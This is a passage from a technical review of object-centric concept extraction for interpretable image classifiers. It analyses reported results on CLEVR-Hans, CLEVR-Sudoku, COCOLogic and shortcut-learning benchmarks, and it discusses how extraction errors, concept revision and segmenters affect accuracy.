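Colour is the weakest attribute, even after adjusting for the lower chance of guessing correctly among eight colours. If guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the last row becomes 95 for size, 94 for shape, 82 for colour and 94 for material.

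Not all slot models share D-OCB's trouble with colour. For the Neural Concept Binder, which finds its concepts by clustering, Stammer and colleagues report only averages over attributes, but these are high enough to set a lower limit on colour accuracy. On CLEVR, decision trees trained on 2,000 labelled examples predicted the four attributes from the codes with a mean accuracy of 97.3%, so colour accuracy was at least 89% even if the other three were perfect. On CLEVR-Easy, where only shape and colour matter, the mean was 99.0%, so colour accuracy was at least 98%. D-OCB's trouble with colour therefore probably comes from its small number of labels.

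### What a person reads in the codes

High accuracy does not guarantee that a person can understand the codes. Stammer and colleagues trained a classifier on the Neural Concept Binder's codes to recognize three simple classes, each defined by one object. They listed the codes that mattered most for each class, then looked at example objects to work out what those codes meant.

| True rule | Meaning of the listed codes | Resulting interpretation |
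|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube | Gray (three codes), red or gray, large | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | Cube, small (four codes) | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | Sphere, blue (two codes), small or blue, blue or green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

Each interpretation lacks one attribute of the true rule: shape in the first class, material in the second and size in the third.

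The codes also don't match attribute values one to one. Four of them mean "small", and several cover more than one colour. Some blocks mix different kinds of attribute. In block H, for example, H4 means blue and H5 means red or gray, but H1 means small. The block may separate large objects by colour but put small objects in their own cluster. A small cube's colour would then be missing from block H, though other blocks might still hold it.

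Models for CLEVR-Easy have fewer blocks, but one of these models showed similar faults. Its shape block had a clear cluster for each of the three shapes and a fourth, ambiguous cluster. Its colour block had one ambiguous cluster and two clusters for purple.

### Missing from the explanation or from the code

An attribute can be missing from an explanation because the extractor did not encode it or because the classifier did not need it. The other rows of the table show that the extractor did encode shape and size, since the same model's explanations use a code for "large" in the first class and a code for "cube" in the second.

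Material is harder to judge, because none of the listed codes stands for it in any class. But the average accuracies have a mean of 97.3% and a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so none of the three trained models can have averaged less than about 93.5% over the four attributes. Even if every error were on material, a decision tree could predict it correctly for at least 74% of objects, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The codes must therefore have contained a good deal of information about material, even if no single code stood for "metal".

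The classifier may not have needed it. If each image showed only the object that defines its class, "large cube", "small cube" and "sphere" would separate the three classes. If the images also contained random objects, as in the original CLEVR-Hans3, the classifier could still recognise the second class largely by the absence of a large gray cube and a large blue sphere.

Stammer and colleagues built the explanations in a way that could also have hidden attributes the classifier used. They summed the importance scores over all images of a class, rescaled them within each block and kept only the codes with scores above 0.25. A code can fall below this limit because other codes in its block share the importance.

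This may have happened with shape in the first class. In scenes with an average of 6.5 random objects, about a quarter of the images in the second class would contain a large gray sphere or cylinder. A classifier that looked only for "a large gray object" would confuse many of them with the first class, so it would struggle to reach the accuracy of over 95% that Stammer and colleagues report. A person who took the interpretation literally would then wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored shape.

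### Reading a whole Sudoku

A class label in CLEVR-Hans3 depends on only two objects, so many errors in reading a scene don't affect the classification. To test extractors more strictly, Stammer and colleagues created CLEVR-Sudoku, a set of 9 × 9 number puzzles in which images replace the digits. Each image shows a single object, and all objects for the same digit share certain attributes. For example, every 1 in a puzzle might be a yellow sphere.

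Each puzzle comes with up to ten example images per digit. A decision tree learns from the images' codes which objects stand for which digit, then reads the filled cells. A search program then completes the grid by the rules of Sudoku. In the standard version, 30 of the 81 cells are empty, and the puzzle fails if the tree misreads any of the other 51.

If errors were independent, the chance of reading every image correctly would be the accuracy for one image raised to the power of the number of images. Stammer and colleagues also tested puzzles with 50 and 10 empty cells, which contain 31 and 71 images respectively.

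| Accuracy per image | 2 images | 31 images | 51 images | 71 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 94% | 39% | 21% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 73% | 60% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

An extractor that seems nearly perfect for a rule about two objects would therefore fail on most of the standard puzzles if its accuracy were 97%, and on two in five if it were 99%.

The puzzles come in two variants. In the simpler one, based on CLEVR-Easy, only shape and colour distinguish the digits. In the other, size and material matter too. The table compares the results with ten examples per digit to the share of puzzles that would be solved if errors were independent.

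| Extractor and variant | Misread digits | Solved if errors were independent | Actually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised slots, CLEVR-Easy | 4.6% | 9% | 44.4% |
| Neural Concept Binder, CLEVR-Easy | 1.4% | 50% | 63.2% |
| Supervised slots, CLEVR | 1.3% | 51% | 77.7% |
| Neural Concept Binder, CLEVR | 4.5% | 10% | 38.2% |

Given the true attributes, the same solver completed every puzzle, so all the failures come from reading the objects. Averaged over the two variants, supervised slots solved about 61% of the puzzles and the Neural Concept Binder about 50%, though each did better on one variant. SysBinder's codes, formed by picking one prototype per block after training, solved none. They got 87% to 89% of the digits wrong, about the same as guessing among nine digits.

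The supervised extractor did worse on CLEVR-Easy, the variant with fewer attributes. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between digits. CLEVR-Easy has only 24 combinations of shape and colour, and nine of them stand for digits. If the digits are random combinations, a misread attribute turns an object into one that stands for another digit about 35% of the time. With CLEVR's 96 combinations, this happens about 8% of the time. Otherwise, the object matches no digit exactly, and the tree may still assign the right one.

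### Why the errors come in clusters

All four systems solved more puzzles than they would have if errors were independent, so the errors were concentrated in some of the puzzles. On CLEVR, the supervised extractor misread an average of 0.66 cells per puzzle, but only 22% of its puzzles failed. Failed puzzles therefore averaged about three wrong cells, compared with about four on CLEVR-Easy.

The decision tree is one likely cause. It learns the digits again for each puzzle, and each digit appears in between five and six cells on average. If the tree learns the wrong distinction between a 3 and a 5, it can get several cells wrong at once.

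For the Neural Concept Binder, differences between trained models add to the effect. After its concepts were revised, as described below, its three CLEVR models solved an average of 49.0% of the puzzles. The average was 72.7% without one model whose slots Stammer and colleagues judged to be poor. Together with the published standard deviations, these averages imply that the three models solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the puzzles. With 2,000 labelled examples, the weakest model's average attribute accuracy before the revision must have been at least 93.5%, so a model can score well on this average and still solve almost no puzzles.

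The all-or-nothing result also depends on the solver, which treats every digit it receives as certain. If a row contains two 5s, the tree has misread at least one cell. A solver that also received a confidence score for each reading could search for the most probable grid that obeys the rules, and might recover from such an error. The class rules in CLEVR-Hans3 don't allow a similar check, because they can't be used to detect a wrong cube colour.

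### Revision by a simulated person and by GPT-4

Stammer and colleagues used CLEVR-Sudoku to test the two ways of revising the codes. One reviser was a decision tree that simulated a person and deleted concepts of little use.

The other reviser was GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. It received images of typical objects for each concept, up to 25 at a time, and listed each object's properties. If the objects of one concept had no property in common, the program deleted the concept. If the objects of two concepts all shared a property, it merged the concepts.

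The next table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, by the number of examples per digit.

| Codes | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy, unrevised | 6.1 | 47.3 | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| CLEVR-Easy, GPT-4 | 34.6 | 48.3 | 54.3 | 61.8 |
| CLEVR-Easy, simulated person | 54.4 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| CLEVR, unrevised | 0.0 | 12.4 | 26.6 | 38.2 |
| CLEVR, GPT-4 | 1.1 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 27.8 |
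| CLEVR, simulated person | 3.2 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 49.0 |

Deleting useless concepts helps most when examples are scarce. With one example per digit, the tree learns from only nine objects. If one block happens to give each object a different symbol, perhaps based on its position, the tree can separate all nine using that block alone and then fail on the puzzle. Deleting such symbols leaves the tree fewer misleading ways to separate the objects.

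GPT-4's largest improvement, from 6.1% to 34.6%, is less reliable than it looks. Results varied so much across the three trained models that one must have solved nearly all its puzzles after the revision, while the other two solved hardly any.

On CLEVR, GPT-4 deleted far more concepts than the simulated person did, and performance with five or ten examples fell. Because the deletion rule requires all of a concept's objects to share a property, even one inconsistent description from GPT-4 can cause the program to delete a good concept. Suppose all 25 objects of a concept are gray and have nothing else in common, and GPT-4 names each colour correctly 97% of the time. The chance that it labels all 25 "gray" is only 47%, so the program would delete the concept more often than not. Requiring only 90% of the objects to agree would make such deletions much less likely.

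The merging rule can also do harm when the descriptions are accurate. If the objects in a "gray" cluster and a "red" cluster all happened to be large, the program would merge the clusters, and the block could no longer distinguish gray from red.

These experiments date from 2024. Newer models would probably describe the objects more consistently, but the merging rule would cause the same problem even with perfect descriptions.

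### Hidden objects and fine texture

Each CLEVR-Sudoku image contains a single object, so extractors don't have to separate objects or handle hidden ones, which is a major source of errors. CLE4EVR, a task in which two objects in a CLEVR-like scene have to match, lets users choose whether objects may hide one another. Bortolotti and colleagues expect such occlusion to complicate both perception and reasoning.

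Hidden objects can affect reasoning when a model learns its concepts from labels alone. Suppose a scene is positive because it contains two gray cubes, but one is completely hidden behind a cylinder. The scene is still labeled positive, although the image doesn't show a matching pair. To predict this label, the extractor would have to misidentify a visible object or invent one. A few such scenes act as noise, but many could distort the concepts.

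Slot-based extractors can also miss fine texture. CLEVR's two materials, shiny metal and matte rubber, differ across an object's entire surface, but a thin scratch might cover only 2% of a cube's pixels. Leaving the scratch out adds little to the pixel reconstruction error, so training on that error does little to make the model store it in a slot. This fits Tiwari and colleagues' warning that compressing objects into concepts filters out fine detail, although they did not measure how much is lost. Training on labels for "scratched" would encourage the model to keep the detail, but only if someone thought to label it.

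### Position and relations

Singh and colleagues report that SysBinder's blocks learn to represent position as well as colour and shape. Position is harder to turn into a discrete concept because it has no natural clusters. Even with full labels, the first slot attention model located few objects precisely.

Average scores can hide how well a system handles rules about relations, which depend on objects' positions. Tiwari and colleagues tested D-OCB on five rules, including "a blue cylinder to the left of a red object" and "a large green object close to a yellow one". With a DINO encoder, 15% of the labels and the logic learner DILP, it averaged 96.9% accuracy across the five rules. But at most about one in nine ordinary CLEVR scenes would satisfy the first rule. If the test images had the same mix, a system that always answered "no" would be right about 89% of the time on that rule.

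CLEVR-Hans7 gives better evidence because its rules involve counts and positions and its classes are the same size. The table shows the accuracy of DILP with D-OCB's concepts and with the true object lists.

| Concepts | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-OCB with DINO, 15% of labels | 92.4% | 89.1% | 3.4 |
| D-OCB with ordinary encoder, 15% of labels | 76.9% | 69.8% | 7.1 |
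| D-OCB with ordinary encoder, 75% of labels | 92.3% | 87.3% | 5.0 |
| True object lists | 94.2% | 93.6% | 0.7 |

Even the best extractor lowers accuracy on the CLEVR-Hans7 test images by 4.5 points, compared with 1.6 on CLEVR-Hans3. Position errors may explain part of the difference, but the CLEVR-Hans7 rules also involve more objects, so there are more chances to misread one. DILP itself also makes mistakes on CLEVR-Hans7, misclassifying more than 6% of the test images even with perfect information about the objects.

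### Confounders without an entry

The last column of this table suggests that some of the reliance on confounders comes from the extractor. The same learner's accuracy hardly drops between training and test images when it uses the true lists, but falls by 3.4 to 7.1 points when it uses extracted concepts. D-OCB learned its concepts from confounded images, so it may have learned to recognise one attribute partly by another that usually accompanied it. Ordinary overfitting to the training images could also contribute, and DILP could have learned different rules from the noisier tables.

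Such a shortcut would not appear in the predictor's explanation. If the extractor recognised large cubes partly by their gray colour, the explanation would list "large" and "cube", as the intended rule requires. Telling the predictor to ignore "gray" would not remove the shortcut, because the colour would already have influenced the entry for "cube".

A confounder that has no entry in the table creates a similar problem. Suppose the large cubes in class 1 were always scratched instead of gray. The scratches would be harmless if they didn't affect the table, because the predictor sees only the table. But they might make the metal look duller, so that the extractor labelled scratched metal cubes "rubber". The predictor could then use "rubber" as a sign of class 1. A person reading the explanation would see that material mattered, but not that a scratch was the cause. Telling the predictor to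 ignore the cube's material in class 1 might stop it from using this shortcut, but the extractor would still mislabel scratched cubes, which would make any other rule that depends on material less reliable.

Mixed codes limit correction in another way. With the code that means "small or blue", a person cannot forbid size without also forbidding blue.

Someone can add a missing entry without further training only if the slots already contain the information needed to recognize it. Stammer and colleagues could add "left" and "right" to the Neural Concept Binder by storing new examples, because its blocks already held the objects' positions. If the encoder had discarded the scratches, new examples of scratched cubes would have the same block vectors as smooth ones. Separating the two would then require training the extractor further, with images or labels that make the scratches matter.

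## Extracting object-level concepts from photographs

Each CLEVR scene comes with a complete list of its objects and their attributes, but photographs usually don't. Even the number of objects in a photograph is ambiguous, since a car's wheels could count as separate objects. No fixed set of attributes covers every useful description, because a dog can be wet, spotted or asleep. Datasets such as COCO label the kinds of object in a photograph but not their colours or materials, so researchers usually can't check whether an extracted attribute is correct.

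Slots also separate objects less well in photographs than in rendered scenes, and DINOSAUR missed most of the objects in COCO photographs. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses large pretrained models to find and describe the objects, so only the predictor needs training.

### From boxes to concepts

The OCB method starts with a detector that draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a certainty score. As the detector, Steinmann and colleagues tried both Mask R-CNN, which was trained to detect COCO's object categories, and Segment Anything (SAM), a general model that outlines objects of any kind.

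Many boxes are useless, so OCB filters them. When it uses Mask R-CNN, it drops boxes that cover less than 1% or more than 85% of the image, and boxes with a certainty below 0.2. It then goes through the rest from most to least certain and drops any box whose overlap (shared area divided by combined area) with a kept box exceeds 0.5. It keeps at most k of the remaining boxes.

These filters are better at removing duplicates than parts. A wheel whose box fills 5% of the car's box has an overlap of only 0.05, so the filters can keep both boxes. The filters also remove small objects. In a 640 × 480 pixel photograph, the 1% limit corresponds to a square with sides of about 55 pixels, and a distant dog can easily be smaller than that.

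OCB crops the image to each remaining box, resizes the crop and passes it to SpLiCE. SpLiCE builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and describes an image by a few weighted words from a large vocabulary. OCB also applies SpLiCE to the whole image, combines all the descriptions and passes the result to a linear layer, which predicts the label.

### Two dogs and a car

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a car. The table below lists invented SpLiCE scores for the whole image and the three crops, and its last three rows show three ways to combine them.

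| | "Dog" | "Car" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Crop of the first dog | 0.8 | 0 |
| Crop of the second dog | 0.6 | 0 |
| Crop of the car | 0 | 0.9 |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Count of non-zero scores | 3 | 2 |

The maximum keeps the strongest evidence for each concept but loses the number of objects, so it would be the same without the second dog. The sum does change with the second dog, but a single dog that scores 0.8 in the whole image and 0.9 in its crop could also produce 1.7.

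The count ignores how strong the scores are. Two dogs give a count of 3 because the whole image is also counted, and a faint trace of "dog" in the crop of the car would raise it to 4. Steinmann and colleagues also tried keeping both the sum and the count.

All of these lose the link between a concept and its object because they produce a single list of concepts for the whole image. If the list contains "red", it doesn't show whether the car or a dog is red.

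OCB can preserve the link by placing the four rows side by side, but this usually lowered accuracy compared with the sum or maximum. Steinmann and colleagues attribute the loss to the larger number of inputs. Another likely reason is that the linear layer has separate weights for each row, but the rows are ordered by the detector's certainty, so their order varies between photographs. A linear layer also only adds up its inputs, so it can't make "red" count only when the same row contains "car".

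### How much the objects add

Steinmann and colleagues compared OCB with a concept bottleneck model that uses only the whole image. OCB describes each image with more concepts, which could by itself improve results, so they also tested a whole-image model with about as many non-zero concepts as OCB. The first three columns of the table show mean average precision, because photographs in those datasets can have several labels, and the last two show accuracy. All figures are percentages.

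| Model | Pascal VOC | COCO, broad categories | COCO, fine categories | SUN397 | COCOLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.4 | 84.7 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Whole image, more concepts | 82.9 | 86.3 | 61.7 | 74.9 | 60.0 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 87.3 | 64.1 | 75.3 | 68.8 |

Object-level concepts helped on every dataset, though hardly at all on SUN397, which consists of scenes such as "sky" and "mountain". Extra concepts for the whole image account for half or more of the improvement on COCO but little of it on COCOLogic, where OCB with Mask R-CNN gains a further 8.8 points.

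That gain depends heavily on the detector, since using SAM instead adds only 2.4 points. Mask R-CNN was trained on COCO, and COCOLogic defines its classes by COCO's object categories, so a box from this detector is evidence that the photograph contains one of the relevant categories. OCB discards the category name that Mask R-CNN assigns to each box. Steinmann and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison of applying the class rules directly to those names.

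The number of boxes made little difference. With the sum, one box gave 67.8% on COCOLogic, three gave 68.8% and ten gave 65.4%. One crop can't show how several objects relate, so most of the gain seems to come from a closer look at one object. Steinmann and colleagues attribute the decline after three boxes to faulty and duplicate detections, which are especially harmful when a rule forbids a category. With the maximum, the score on COCO's broad categories kept rising, from 85.6% with one box to 87.3% with ten.

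No method of combining the scores was best in every case. With seven boxes, the count was 2.3 points better than the maximum on Pascal VOC but 5.5 points worse on COCOLogic. With Mask R-CNN, accuracy on COCOLogic ranged from 59.8% to 68.8% across the combinations of method and number of boxes that Steinmann and colleagues tried. A poor choice can therefore eliminate the benefit of using objects.

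### The ten rules of COCOLogic

Steinmann and colleagues created COCOLogic because earlier tests of concept models mostly required recognising one kind of object. Each of its ten classes is a logical combination of COCO categories. In the table, "either A or B" excludes images that contain both.

| Class | Rule | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied Interior | A couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 |
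| Empty Seat | A couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
| Leash vs Licence | Either a dog or a car | 4,188 |
| Odd Ride Out | Exactly one category of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus | 3,570 |
| Rural Animal Scene | A cow, horse or sheep, and no person | 2,965 |
| Personal Transport | A person, and either a bicycle or a car | 279 |
| Breakfast Guests | A bowl, and a dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep | 169 |
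| Pair of Pets | Exactly two categories of cat, dog and bird | 56 |
| Ambiguous Pairs | Either a cat or a dog, and either a bicycle or a motorcycle | 36 |
| Animal Meets Traffic | A horse, cow or sheep, and a car, bus or traffic light | 24 |

The rules count categories, not individual objects. Two dogs are not a "Pair of Pets", and the photograph with two dogs and a car belongs to "Odd Ride Out" because it contains exactly one kind of vehicle, regardless of the second dog. This helps explain why counting scores works badly on this dataset, even though the dataset seems to be partly about counting.

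The classes are also very uneven in size. The five largest contain 98% of the images, and the largest alone contains a third. If the test images have the same proportions, a model could misclassify every image in the five smallest classes and lose only about two points of accuracy. These small classes include most of the rules that combine several kinds of object, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model handles those rules.

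Steinmann and colleagues kept only images that satisfy exactly one rule. This makes the labels unambiguous but adds conditions that are not part of the rules. A photograph with a car, no dog and no other vehicle satisfies both "Leash vs Licence" and "Odd Ride Out", so it is not in the dataset. Every "Leash vs Licence" photograph with a car therefore also shows a bicycle, motorcycle or bus. A model could use that second vehicle as a clue without learning the stated rule, and this would not be detectable from test accuracy, because the same filter applies to the test images.

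### Better results without objects

A linear layer is poorly suited to rules such as "either a dog or a car, but not both". Suppose a dog adds d to the score, a car adds c and the layer adds a constant b. To accept a dog alone and a car alone, d + b and c + b must both be positive, so their sum, d + c + 2b, must be positive. To reject a photograph with both and one with neither, d + c + b and b must both be negative, so the same sum must be negative. No values of d, c and b meet both requirements. With ten classes the limit is less strict, because other classes can outscore this one when both objects or neither are present.

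The later results that Turan and colleagues report for their Neural Concept Verifier suggest that this limit matters. The table places them beside OCB's.

| Model | Input to the predictor | COCOLogic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear concept model | Whole-image concepts | 58.8% |
| OCB with SAM, linear | Concepts of the image and its objects | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 65.8% |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN, linear | Concepts of the image and its objects | 68.8% |
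| Nonlinear concept model | Whole-image concepts | 70.1% |
| Neural Concept Verifier | Whole-image concepts | 75.4% |

Replacing the linear predictor with a nonlinear one raised accuracy by 11.3 points without any information about separate objects. Adding that information to the linear model instead raised accuracy by 10.0 points. Some of OCB's benefit may therefore come from making up for a weak predictor. Testing a nonlinear predictor with object concepts would help settle this, but neither paper does so.

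The verifier's 75.4% accuracy is not evidence for object-level concepts either, because its concepts also describe only the whole image. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the prover-verifier game. Turan and colleagues say that the models they compare on each dataset share a concept extractor, but on COCOLogic the two ordinary concept models use SpLiCE's short lists of words, while the verifier starts with CLIP's similarity to every word in the vocabulary and then selects 32. This richer input could explain part of the verifier's 5.3-point lead over the nonlinear model. The verifier's accuracy also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

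The linear model's 58.8% appears in both papers with the same standard deviation, 0.09 points, so it is probably one result reported twice.

### Pretrained segmenters against slots

OCB shows that a concept model for photographs can work without slots. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that pretrained segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. It compares two such models, HQES and SAM, with FT-DINOSAUR, a fine-tuned successor to DINOSAUR, on rendered scenes with realistic objects. HQES was trained on 151,000 images and SAM on 11 million.

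| Model | MOVi-C: foreground ARI | MOVi-C: mBO | MOVi-E: foreground ARI | MOVi-E: mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The difference is largest for mBO, which measures how well each mask fits its object. On the crowded scenes of MOVi-E, HQES scored more than twice as high as the slot model.

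Unlike slot models, the segmenters were trained on images with object masks. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and question why object-centric learning should avoid such labels when good segmenters already exist. Their argument is strong for someone who wants a working concept extractor. It is weaker for kinds of images on which no segmenter has been trained, or where the useful division into objects differs from the one in the segmenter's training masks.

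### Removing a misleading background

Rubinstein and colleagues then tested whether better masks protect a classifier against shortcuts. For each mask, they painted everything outside the object gray, cropped the image to the object and enlarged it. CLIP classified the cropped image by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of" followed by a class name. This requires no training, but the system has to choose which mask shows the object that matters.

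Rubinstein and colleagues chose the mask in two ways. The first picks the mask for which CLIP gives the correct label the highest probability, so it needs the correct label. They include it to measure the quality of the masks, not for practical use. The second needs no label and chooses the mask based on how certain the predictions of five versions of CLIP are.

The table shows percentage accuracy on three datasets with misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and its score is the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. ImageNet-9 places objects on backgrounds from other classes. ImageNet-D contains generated images of objects in odd settings, such as plates in a swimming pool.

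| Masks | Choice of mask | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Without the label | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES | Without the label | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | With the label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | With the label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

The paper's most impressive figures are in the last row, where HQES uses the label. Without the label, HQES still helps greatly on ImageNet-D, but the gain on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.4 points to 3.2, and accuracy on ImageNet-9 falls below that of plain CLIP. The task therefore requires both finding the objects and deciding which of them the label refers to. Correcting a model's heatmaps required the same knowledge.

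Choosing a mask by using the label could favor the wrong one, such as a patch of water that makes "water bird" more likely. This seems rare. Rubinstein and colleagues found five such cases in a sample of 100 Waterbirds images, and the true masks gave 96.7%, close to the 96.0% in the table. The last row is therefore a fair estimate of the performance the masks allow, but no available system reaches it without using the label.

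HQES beat FT-DINOSAUR with every method of choosing the mask. But the test used slots only to draw masks, then discarded the slot vectors and gave CLIP the cropped pixels. It therefore shows that a segmenter draws better outlines, but provides little evidence about how well a slot's contents describe an object. The test also fixed the number of slots at five.

### What slots may still offer

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) did test the slot vectors, using questions about rendered scenes from three datasets, including scenes with new combinations of familiar properties. Slot models did better in the harder tests and when computing power or the amount or variety of training data was limited. Ordinary image features matched and sometimes beat them in the easier tests, but usually needed large, varied training data and a larger predictor. Since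 the comparison was with features of the whole image, it doesn't show that slots would beat a segmenter followed by the same encoder.

Li and colleagues attribute their simulated robot arm's greater success with slots to the slots' limited capacity. A feature vector for the whole image can mix the cube, the goal and the table, so the robot's controller may learn to rely on correlations among them in the training data. Slots compete for each patch, which makes it harder for one slot to encode the whole scene. Providing more vectors did not help by itself. The success rate was 31.7% with 16 patch vectors per camera, about the same as with one vector for the whole image (32.6%), but 55.0% with seven slots.

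The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Li and colleagues did not measure what the whole-image vector relied on. The training and test episodes also come from the same random generator with different seeds, so a correlation between the cube's position and the goal's, for example, should be the same in both. A model that fails on new positions under these conditions may just have memorised too much about its 1,000 demonstrations. Testing for a shortcut would require test episodes in which the correlation differs from training.

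Li and colleagues also cite work by Chapin and colleagues, which found that slots helped robots cope with changes in lighting, texture and clutter. That is closer to a test of shortcut learning, because the scene itself changes. Li and colleagues did not include a segmenter in their comparison, so their results can't show whether slots are necessary or whether any division into objects would work.

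Segmenters currently find objects in photographs better than slot-based models do. However, slot-based models represent each slot as a vector that methods such as SysBinder can divide into attributes, and they can learn how to group the image from errors in the predicted label. These advantages matter most when researchers want to learn concepts without labels, but the evidence that such concepts are accurate comes mainly from rendered scenes.

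### Shortcut tests on photographs

Steinmann and colleagues did not test OCB for shortcut learning. Its predictor always receives concepts from the whole image as well as from the objects, so it can still use "grass" to recognise a cow. The object boxes also include some background. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge that object-level concepts don't prevent shortcuts, though such concepts are easier to examine.

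The datasets that Rubinstein and colleagues used mostly test for shortcuts that depend on the background. UrbanCars comes closest to testing for a shortcut that depends on another object. It combines cut-out cars with a city or country background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Cutting out the car with HQES masks removes both the background and the second object. With these masks, CLIP's accuracy for the worst combination rose from 87.2% to 95.2% without the label and to 100% with it.

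The same remedy would not help with the gray cube, because a mask that keeps the cube also keeps its colour. Unlike CLEVR-Hans, none of the photographic datasets in these studies links a label to an attribute of the object itself. Good results on misleading backgrounds therefore don't show that an extractor could expose a shortcut based on such an attribute.

Real photographs also make the validation-test gap harder to interpret. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in typical and unusual places, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points more accurate on the typical ones. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background with HQES masks, the gap was still 8.5 points. They conclude that the unusual photographs are probably harder for reasons other than the background. CLEVR-Hans largely avoids this problem because the same program generates the images with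 and without the confounder.

A photographic version of the gray cube confounder might define a class as images containing a dog and a car, and include only black dogs in the training images. COCO's annotations could identify the dogs and cars, but someone would have to label the dogs' colours. Editing the colours by computer would avoid that labelling and keep the photographs otherwise alike, but the edits could leave traces that become a new confounder.
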